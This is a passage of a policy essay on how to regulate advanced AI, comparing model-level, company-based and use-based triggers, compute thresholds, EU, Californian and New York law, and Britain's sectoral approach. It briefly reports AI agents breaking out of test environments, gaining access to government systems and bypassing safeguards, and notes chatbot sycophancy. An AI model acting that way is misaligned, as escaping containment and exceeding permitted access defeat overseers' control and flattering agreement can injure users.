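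Some faults also fall on both sides of the division. Many chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. The British institute has studied sycophancy as a property of models, and found in April 2026 that the way users phrase their messages affects how sycophantic the replies are. But if a chatbot agrees with a patient who wants to stop taking a heart drug, the result can be a medical injury. The developer can reduce sycophancy in training, while a clinician can say how much agreement is harmful and when reassurance is the right response. Neither the FDA nor a model-level agency could handle this fault well alone.

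Deciding who should have early access to a dangerous model also requires domain knowledge. An expert in hacking can explain what the model does to unpatched software, but banking and energy regulators are more likely to know which firms are most exposed and how quickly those firms can fix their software without interrupting payments or electricity. Anthropic had to make these judgements itself when it chose the partners for Mythos Preview.

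A model-level agency would not need to know everything, because a statute could require it to consult affected regulators before ordering a change or withdrawal, with a short exception for emergencies. The statute could also specify whose order prevails in a conflict and let the agency exempt a particular product while a safer version is being tested. In the pharmacy example, the FDA would have warned the agency about the prescription checker, and the agency could have ordered the developer to restrict questions about lethal doses to verified medical products. But consultation takes time, and regulators that dislike each other can use it to obstruct. The American center had coordination problems even though it had no power to order anything.

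### Ball's argument about incentives

In 2024, Dean Ball, who later wrote with Ramakrishnan in favour of rules for large developers, made a separate argument against model-level agencies. It would apply even if such an agency had all the expertise it needed. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* uses SB 1047, a Californian bill, as its example. The version then before the legislature would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive safety certifications from developers. Legislators removed the division that August, and the governor vetoed the bill in September.

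Ball assumes that AI will eventually threaten the income of powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators respond to political pressure from such groups. He then imagines working at the new division. If AI caused a real catastrophe, the FBI and state prosecutors would take over much of the work. Otherwise, the staff would have little to do and would keep looking for risks to prove their value.

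Suppose parents start teaching their children at home with AI and public schools lose pupils. Teachers' unions ask whether the models are biased or might tell a child how to make a bomb. The division has no authority over education, but it regulates the models, and legislators control its budget. It re-examines the developer's certification, decides the paperwork is inadequate and demands internal records. Legislators reward it with more staff and wider powers. The version of SB 1047 that Ball discussed would have made this easier by letting the division decide how much computing power a modified model had to use before the law covered it. Ball saw nothing to stop the division from choosing a threshold that would cover most AI products in education or law.

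The testing institutes' experience supports the assumption about political pressure better than the prediction of growth. The White House has dismissed one head of the American center, stopped it from publishing and drawn its staff closer, but this pressure has made the center quieter rather than more intrusive. Britain's institute has narrowed in some ways and broadened in others. In 2025 it adopted what Beaumont calls a more focused remit and replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". Yet it also studies political persuasion, workplace productivity and whether chatbots misinform voters, subjects some distance from weapons and hacking. This breadth burdens companies little because the institute has no power over them, so an agency that could subpoena records would be a better test of Ball's theory.

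An agency may also widen its remit for honest reasons. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear, while ignoring jobs, privacy and inequality. The British institute took up sycophancy because it is a real fault in models. Ball's argument is a reason to distrust an agency that says it has found a new risk, but it cannot show that the risk is imaginary. His example of an idle agency is also less plausible after the events of 2026, which would have given a model regulator plenty to investigate.

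One reader of Ball's essay replied that having no agency could be worse, because after a scandal politicians would rush through a new law that might be broader than anything a regulator with too little to do would attempt. Both this prediction and Ball's own story are guesses about politics, though neither is far-fetched. Ball's point about thresholds is more concrete and easier to act on. A legislature can name the hazards that an agency may consider, reserve changes to its remit for itself and make the agency's powers expire unless legislators renew them. Those limits would make it harder for the agency to expand, but also to respond to a danger that nobody had thought to name.

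## Whether to regulate models, companies or uses

Besides naming the hazards a new regulator may consider, a legislature has to say whom the regulator can give orders to. Medicines and banking have a rough boundary, because most companies clearly either sell drugs or take deposits or do not. AI development has no such boundary, because a student who fine-tunes a small chatbot over a weekend is developing AI just as OpenAI is. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a separate legal category for the most advanced systems as one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government mostly agree. They agree less about how to define that category, which can depend on the model, the company that makes it or what people do with it.

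### Counting the computation used in training

Most laws aimed at models use training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a standard way to estimate it for many large language models:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

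Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for its strictest rules on models, but less than 40% of the 10²⁶ threshold that American state bills have used. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

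A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by how long they run, their top speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not change whether the Llama model exceeds either threshold.

The main attraction of a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before training begins. EU law requires a developer that expects to cross the threshold to notify the Commission within two weeks, even if the model does not yet exist, which gives more warning than any test of a finished model could. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, and that a high threshold exempts developers who cannot afford such large training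 runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that governments can also track the scarce chips and energy that training requires.

Training compute does not show what a model is for. The EU uses a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but only if the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. A chess program or a weather model trained with ten times that amount would normally fall outside the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy.

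### What the count misses

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It was much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming, and it improved further when it was given more time to reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan use o1 to show that the computation used to run a model can matter as much as the computation used to train it.

A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to generate one token, so an answer with 1,000 tokens of reasoning takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, and one with 100,000 tokens takes a hundred times more. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one cannot, even though the model's training compute is the same. Legislators could also count the computation used to run the model, but then a harmless model could cross the EU threshold just by being popular, since a billion of the longer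 answers would use 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold.

Small models may match the abilities of larger ones while staying below a compute threshold. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that any of OpenAI's mini models reached 10²⁶. Developers can also run dozens of small models together, each working on part of a task, and the group might be as dangerous as one large model even though none of them crosses a threshold.

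Distillation makes small models stronger still. Suppose a developer trains a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Another company uses that model to generate a trillion tokens of worked solutions, then trains a 20-billion-parameter model on those and four trillion tokens of ordinary text, using 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the company keeps the solutions private, the Commission's guidelines require it to add the roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to generate them, but not the computation used to train the large model. The total is about a quarter of the EU threshold, even though training the large model took twelve times the threshold. If one company had made both models, the small one might still be covered, because the guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

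Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards its successes, also makes training compute a weaker measure of danger. When governments first proposed compute thresholds, people usually assumed that about 99% of the computation went into learning to predict text. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers estimated that later training used 10 to 20%, and many expected that share to rise. A law can count this later training too, as California's does. But if a given amount of reinforcement learning improves a model's hacking more than the same amount of text prediction, two models with equal compute totals can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

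Counting computation also requires many small decisions. If a training run crashes and engineers restart it from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a model covered by the law produces a more efficient design, does the law also cover the next model, which needs much less computation because it uses that design? The Commission has answered some of these questions. It counts the computation used to privately generate synthetic text for training, even if the developer discards 90% of the text, but not the computation used in failed experiments that only taught the staff something. Another government could reasonably answer differently, and a company near the threshold would have an incentive to arrange its training around the answers.

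A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. The California State Assembly's analysis of *SB 1047*, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, describes one attempt to address this. The bill would have covered a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. The EU's threshold has no cost condition. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and European governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

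A statute could instead apply to models that have dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan advise caution, because researchers still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Such a rule would also give developers a reason not to look for dangers, the same incentive Ramakrishnan sees in liability law. A rule based on general ability would create less of this incentive, because companies like to advertise high scores in mathematics and programming.

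### A trigger based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger for regulation on the company. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or require both a large budget and a large model.

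They expect such a trigger to need fewer updates, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology. They estimate that between five and ten American companies are at the frontier, few enough for officials to know them all. Generalist legislators can also understand a budget more easily than the details of a training run. However, a regulator would still need accounting rules to divide shared costs, such as those of a cloud company's new data centre that serves both its AI researchers and its ordinary customers.

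Ball and Ramakrishnan also take from banking the idea that rules can depend on a firm's size. This makes sense for banks, since a big bank usually does more damage when it fails than a small one does. Spending on AI research is a less reliable guide to danger, because thieves or the company itself may put an expensive model's weights online, where people with tiny budgets can use them.

Company-based rules have a clearer advantage for risks that do not come from any particular model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful models. A poorly vetted employee might sabotage the systems that protect the company's research. Managers might secretly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures. A rule requiring tests of each large model would not cover any of these cases.

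Some dangers arise from a combination of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks information about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Both might pass separate tests. If the agent could query the weaker model, the two together would pose a danger that neither test revealed.

A company-based law also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers fine-tune their models, combine them and connect them to new tools, so a duty to publish a report on each new model requires a rule about which changes count. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a covered company would report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous behaviour in any of its systems. It would also report major decisions between those reports, whether or not it called the result a new model.

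These advantages come mostly from the duties, which a legislature could also impose on companies identified by the size of their models. A statute might, for example, require good security and regular reports from anyone who has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the problems of counting compute. So the case for supervising whole companies is stronger than the case for using their budgets to decide which ones to supervise.

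### Companies below the line

The risk that a company could escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries is not very serious. Banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are so few companies at the frontier that a sudden split into four firms that each spend $900 million would be hard to miss.

A more serious objection concerns companies that are genuinely small. The firm in the distillation example might spend $50 million a year and publish its model's weights. If the model could help a novice make a weapon, it would be as dangerous as the same model released by a company with a hundred times the budget, and perhaps more so, since nobody could withdraw the published weights. A threshold low enough to cover this firm would also cover many start-ups that pose no unusual risk.

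Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their proposal may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers. They argue that it would still be necessary, since the newest and least understood risks would probably appear at the leading companies first. If only a few smaller firms had dangerous models, a second set of company rules might cover them. If the models spread more widely, they say they have no very good answer. Strict controls on who may possess a powerful model could threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They think large investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be amply justified in that situation.

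This brings them close to the advocates of resilience about how to handle models that are already widespread. They disagree about the earlier period, when only a few companies have the dangerous capability and a government could still require those companies to test it, secure it and warn the likely victims.

### Rules for uses, and the Texas bill

A use-based trigger avoids most of these measurement problems. If a law covers everyone who uses AI to hire, it does not matter how much computation went into the hiring tool. Use-based laws can also cover a small firm with a distilled model, and a frontier developer that uses its own model to trade shares.

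Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based regulation, which supporters often present as the lighter option, can burden more people than rules for models do, because there are many more users than developers. If ten developers each spent 20,000 hours a year on compliance, the total would be 200,000 hours, compared with 400,000 hours if 10,000 companies that use AI each spent only 40.

Their main example is HB 1709, a kind of civil rights bill for AI that the Texas legislature seriously considered until mid-March 2025. Lawmakers proposed the same basic framework in at least a dozen states. The bill would have required developers, distributors and corporate users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect whether, or on what terms, a consumer got a job or services such as banking, insurance, healthcare or education.

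The difficulty was the word "decision". According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the bill's definition covered smaller choices made along the way as well as clear cases, such as an insurer letting software accept or reject claims. An employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, or to use a chatbot to help write the job description. Companies would also have had to answer technical questions about AI systems that experts struggle with, and some might have chosen not to use AI at all.

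In their example, Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business posting the advertisement, but by their own account the bill exempted users that counted as small businesses under federal rules, so a medium-sized employer would fit better. They also read the definition about as broadly as its words allow, and admit that a court might have rejected the results as absurd. No court ruled on that reading, because in June 2025 Texas enacted a much narrower law, HB 149, instead.

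HB 1709 shows that a badly drafted use-based law can be very burdensome, but not that such laws usually are. A rule limited to software that makes the final decision on a loan would affect far fewer people and be easier to follow. The bill was also aimed at discrimination, which the lender or employer is often best placed to detect, so a model-level regulator would not have made it unnecessary. For the risks that concern Ball and Ramakrishnan most, such as misalignment, the more important objection to use-based rules is that they may come too late.

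The European Union has also had trouble with use-based rules. In 2026 its legislators postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses to December 2027, and those on high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Act's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as scheduled.

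### The tests in Europe, California and New York

Three laws now contain a trigger for the most advanced models, although New York's does not take effect until January. None uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the model | More than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption; high capability or a Commission decision also counts | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
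| Test for the company | None | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Who can change the test | The Commission | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | The legislature, with yearly reports from the new office |
| Status in December 2026 | In force; fines possible since August | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

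The EU's test is the most flexible. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as amended to 27 July 2026), a model belongs to the strictest class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to meet that test. Its developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests, but under the Commission's guidelines, good safeguards are not a reason to remove a model from the class.

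The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include how autonomous the model is, which tools it can use and how many people use it. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The small distilled model could therefore come under the strictest rules if it were capable enough or had wide enough reach, but the Commission would first have to notice it. Publishing the weights would not exempt it.

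California's law applies one test to the model and another to the company. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents. Only large developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a plan for catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

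A revenue test, unlike a spending test, can miss a company that spends heavily before it sells anything, and it works worst for a company that never sells its best model. Suppose investors give a new company $3 billion and it spends most of the money on training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Until it sells something, it has almost no revenue and escapes California's heavier duties, including those on internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover the company in its first year, and the EU's test would presume its model to be in the strictest class if the company put it on the European market.

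New York originally planned something closer to a spending test. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The bill also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul then negotiated amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same definitions as California's law and no clause on distillation.

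The change spares companies that operate in both states from following two different definitions, but it removed the provision that dealt most directly with capable small models. New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, and its law applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build products on someone else's model are not frontier developers. The software firms behind the triage tool, the banking assistant and the mathematics tutor would therefore be outside the law.

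Which models a law covers depends on where it sets its compute threshold. The EU presumes that Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, belongs to its most strictly regulated class, while California and New York do not treat it as a frontier model. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, expects legal definitions to diverge further. It wants Congress to have the federal testing center consult industry and develop a definition that is based on the capabilities relevant to the risks and can change over time.

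All three laws provide for updates, but at different speeds. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new statute. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but the figure was still 10²⁵ in the July text. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions, and the legislature then has to act on the advice. The department must prefer tests that are simple, that a company can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

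### Whether an imperfect boundary defeats the argument

A critic could say these problems undermine the whole case for a model-level regulator. If nobody can define the models that need oversight, a law will either miss the dangerous ones or cover thousands of harmless ones.

Sectoral regulators have the same kind of problem. The FDA has trouble deciding when software that advises doctors, such as the triage tool, is a medical device, but few people conclude from this that medical devices should go unregulated. Legislators often use rough tests, and Ball and Ramakrishnan, who object to compute thresholds, say that using a proxy is not in itself a reason to reject a law.

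The boundary matters much more to the choice of remedy, because how accurate it needs to be depends on what the law requires of the companies inside it. If California's law covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer has to publish a report that it might have published anyway. If a law required a licence before release, the same mistake could delay a useful product for months and might ruin a small company. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe possible duties ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face. A crude boundary is good enough for disclosure, but a power to block releases needs a more accurate one, or at least a quick way to exempt harmless models.

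Missing a dangerous model is harder to excuse. All size-based triggers work best for new capabilities, because the first model to have one has usually been large and expensive. Open models may match it within months, and later models may need far less computation. A regulator of frontier developers would therefore have real control over a new hacking or biological capability only for a limited time. Even a short period has some value, since a few weeks' notice of Mythos Preview in April 2026 helped banks and software makers prepare. A critic who thinks the period is too short to justify a new agency could still support a law that requires tests and early warnings.

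California's legislators anticipated part of this problem when they wrote, in the findings at the start of SB 53, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that additional legislation may then be needed. They did not specify what that legislation would be. Moving the compute threshold would do very little about a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. Most of the remaining defences would be those of hospitals, banks and DNA suppliers, which sectoral regulators can already oversee or could oversee if Congress gave them the authority.

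## Britain's reliance on sector regulators since 2023

Britain offers a test of premise 5, which holds that existing agencies cannot cover the most serious risks of general-purpose models even when a government coordinates them. The British government set its regulators to work on AI in March 2023, and the policy has lasted nearly four years, under two governing parties and three prime ministers. The United States is a weaker test because Congress has never given its agencies the job of covering general-purpose AI between them, so the gaps among their remits could simply result from neglect.

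### Five principles and a central team

The white paper that began the policy proposed no new regulator and, at least to begin with, no new law. Existing regulators would apply five principles within their own remits:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and obtain a remedy

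For an employer's AI recruitment tool, for example, the Equality and Human Rights Commission could interpret fairness through equality law and the Information Commissioner's Office could do so through data protection law, without waiting for Parliament to legislate. Many consultation respondents saw advantages in legally requiring regulators to consider the principles. Ministers answered in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) that a non-statutory system would be easier to adapt.

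Because a risk could fall between two regulators' remits, the white paper also proposed a central government function to monitor AI risks across the economy and help regulators coordinate. By February 2024 the department had recruited a team to assess cross-sector risks. It planned a register of AI risks and a steering committee of officials and regulators, and promised to review gaps in regulators' powers and remits.

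The central function was a team of civil servants with no legal power over companies. It could still have made the system work by finding gaps and persuading ministers to fill them, so a lot depended on whether anyone carried out the review.

### The exception for general-purpose models

The February 2024 document kept this approach for most AI. Its section 5.2 explains why the most capable general-purpose systems might need something else.

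The department preferred to regulate uses of AI because it believed that risk depends on where and how people use the technology. But a single flaw in a general-purpose model can cause harm in many places. If a biased model underlies automated processes in healthcare and recruitment, for example, both may discriminate.

The department acknowledged that some regulators could already enforce the law against developers, as the Information Commissioner's Office could when a model processes personal data. But it said general-purpose systems had too many possible uses to fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that train them. Those rules mostly applied to the organisations that deploy AI, which might be unable to identify or reduce the risks. The department concluded that these systems had "the least coverage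 by existing regulation while presenting some of the greatest potential risk".

It illustrated the problem with an invented accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, which buys a recruitment tool from a British software company. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, Ms Smith, who brings a discrimination claim. The bias comes from a foundation model that a foreign company trained on old employment data. Equality law would usually hold the accountancy firm responsible, and the software company only in limited circumstances. The foreign developer, which was best able to prevent the bias, would probably escape liability.

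The government largely conceded premise 2 here, and the concession deserves extra weight because the government was defending the sectoral approach. The statement is weaker support for premise 5, because the department wrote that existing law "may not" deal with the risks effectively and had not yet reviewed regulators' powers. Premise 5 requires someone to check every agency, and the department was giving an informed opinion before doing so.

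The department expected every country to need binding rules for these developers eventually, but it set demanding conditions for introducing them in Britain. Ministers would have to find that existing safeguards were no longer adequate and identify a targeted remedy. They would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, conclude that existing legal powers were insufficient, and be confident that new rules would not unduly harm innovation or competition. Until then, Britain would rely on voluntary commitments, which the department warned would become much harder to manage if more companies started building highly capable models.

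### Plans, money and a missing bill

The government asked 14 regulators to publish plans for AI by 30 April 2024, describing the risks in their sectors, what they were doing about them and whether they had the necessary skills. The regulators published their plans that spring. The government also announced £10 million to help them build expertise, or about £710,000 each if shared equally. The AI Security Institute's annual budget is now more than six times the full £10 million.

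Parliament's early assessments were mixed. In 2024 a House of Lords committee called for the central teams to be resourced sooner and for some regulators to have powers to investigate and impose sanctions, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. That May, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* endorsed the sectoral approach.

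Labour won the general election that July and said in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, that it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. Rijo (2026) points out in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that more than two years later it had introduced no bill to do so. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a witness told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 of rumours that the consultation had slipped into the next year. The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to cover systems such as ChatGPT, because the government had described its subject as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

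One possible explanation for the delay is that Britain feared holding back growth, as a member of the House of Lords said in a June 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Another is that the government was still struggling in October to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

The promised review of regulators' powers also seems to have stalled. In February 2026, three years after the white paper, the MP Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether anyone had completed the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that a Commons committee had requested in 2023. Narayan had not seen one covering AI as a whole. He was reasonably confident about the areas his own department oversaw, but could not say whether regulators elsewhere had looked for gaps, according to the transcript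 in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). One of the main reasons for having a central function was to find risks that fall between departments, but the responsible minister could not say what those risks were.

### An institute that tests by agreement

No statute gives the AI Security Institute powers over AI companies. Its access to unreleased models began with pledges that leading developers made around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. If it finds a dangerous capability, it can discuss safeguards with the developer and inform the rest of the government. It does not certify models as safe, partly because the department doubted in 2024 that the available tests could justify certification.

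The pledges did not work perfectly at first. In May 2024, MPs reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. They called on the next government to identify any company that had refused access in breach of the summit agreement, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Only three months earlier, the government had said it would consider legislating if it lost confidence that all the relevant companies would honour voluntary measures.

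Access later improved. Narayan told MPs in July 2026 that the institute had evaluated all the recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, replied that the institute had been unable to verify the final configuration of the safeguards on GPT-5.5, and that its results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were interim because the testing period had been compressed. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. Both could be right, since a tester can have access to a model but too little time to test it, and the institute has no legal right to insist on more time.

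American policy can affect access too. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said at the same hearing that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

### The minister's case for the existing system

Narayan gave the fullest recent defence of the British approach in his February evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. He argued that governments regulate better when they identify a specific harm than when they treat AI as one subject. A law against discrimination applies whether an employer uses AI or a much simpler statistical method, and most of the relevant laws work by checking compliance after release. He thought AI was more like the internet than like medicines, which need approval before sale. The institute could study the most capable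 models before release, and regulators could enforce the law afterwards.

His best example was online safety. Officials found that some chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act because they did not connect users with each other or search the live web. The government then sought powers in another bill to bring them within the act. Narayan also said that developers would face specific criminal liability over models' ability to create sexual images of children. Parliament can evidently make a rule for developers without creating an AI regulator, at least for a harm it can define precisely.

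Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, asked which regulators could block a dangerous system before deployment. Narayan said the main example that came to mind was a data protection law that sets conditions for automated decisions. He could have added the medical device rules, which require an independent assessment of higher-risk devices before sale. Neither would let a regulator stop the release of a general-purpose model that helps people attack computer networks.

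In July, Narayan defended the institute's lack of legal powers on different grounds. He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had used a law to obtain models before release. Britain was the only one of these countries with early access to the leading closed models, which he credited to the institute's expertise. He did not rule out a statute, but wanted anyone proposing one to show that it would not endanger this access.

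His concern is reasonable. The companies are mostly American, and a developer that resented a British law could release its model in Britain late or not at all. But a statute could leave the present cooperation in place and apply only when a company refused access or ignored a serious finding. The risk to access would then depend mainly on whether companies objected to a power that would rarely affect those already cooperating.

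Maynard suggested to Narayan that Britain could not stop a dangerous model from being released. Narayan agreed, saying "We cannot stop those models," and added that Britain could not stop highly capable Chinese models either. He concluded that it had to prepare for attacks as well as test models, much as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. Britain's inability to stop these releases is a good reason to spend money on resilience, but a weaker reason to forgo a power over closed models, which may have a dangerous capability months before anyone publishes the weights of a similar model.

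### The human rights committee's single regulator

In September 2026, after ten sessions of oral evidence and more than 70 written submissions, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, concluded that the system was failing. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the law as patchy and confused, with many regulators responsible for some AI harms and no single body coordinating them, although the central function was supposed to do so.

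Many of the committee's examples come from areas where sectoral regulation ought to work well. They include software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason and tools that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. In such cases an identifiable organisation uses AI on identifiable people, but those people may never learn that AI was involved, and it can be hard to find out why the AI produced a particular result.

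The committee also criticised how large developers can pass liability down the supply chain to deployers that have less money and are worse placed to prevent harm. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block those that pose unacceptable risks.

The committee wants an AI bill and a single independent regulator with statutory powers. The regulator would monitor harms, receive complaints, write codes of practice and punish companies that break the rules. Duties would apply from design to use and increase with the risk. The committee would ban some uses of AI, such as subliminal techniques, and require advance approval for other systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Rijo reports that the committee would also prohibit developing very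 powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including through an ability to escape human control.

This regulator would have a much wider remit than the model-level regulator in the argument's conclusion, since it would cover a council's fraud-detection software as well as a frontier model. Much of the evidence for it concerns people who cannot discover, understand or challenge a decision. Better transparency rules and better-funded equality and data protection regulators might solve a good part of that problem without giving anyone authority over models. The committee's evidence therefore supports premise 2 more strongly than premise 5.

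### Ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

A second inquiry dealt more directly with frontier AI. Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The committee praised the AI Security Institute but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It also listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, which the table groups by what is missing.

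| What is missing | Gaps on the committee's list |
|---|---|
| Remit: no body has the job | Defining acceptable harms and risk thresholds; controls on training, containment and internal deployment; safeguards for irreversible release |
| Power: nobody can compel a developer or obtain a remedy | Statutory access to models; power to restrict or halt deployment; adequate liability and redress |
| Information: outsiders may not learn of the danger | Independent verification of safety claims; safety evidence before release; mandatory incident reports; protection for whistleblowers |

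Some of the gaps could go in more than one row. Access to models, for example, is a legal power for obtaining information. Irreversible release mainly means publishing a model's weights, and a regulator would need both a remit and a power to prevent it.

Better coordination among regulators would close few of these gaps, because it would give them no new legal powers and developers have no general duty to report incidents. More money would help the institute verify companies' safety claims when the companies allow it, and ministers could define unacceptable risks without legislation. Closing most of the other gaps would require a new legal duty, right or power.

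The committee cited recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, gained access to government systems and bypassed safeguards. These incidents are strong evidence of gaps in containment and reporting, but they provide less support for a power to halt deployment, because an agent that escapes during testing is not yet on the market.

The committee recommended targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It did not expect any single law to solve every problem, and it noted that firms based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

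### The government's position since September

The government had two months to answer the human rights committee, according to Rijo. In October, Narayan, who now attended cabinet, promised in a speech to legislate "wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone. To make the case for expert institutions, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) recounts that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so it created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors. But Parliament also gave those inspectors a legal right to enter factories, whereas the AI Security Institute has no legal right to examine a model.

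The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November, when Byrne questioned him in Parliament. The AI Security Institute had just written to him that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham proposed four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification of how developers manage risks, and the use of AI for good. According to Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies.

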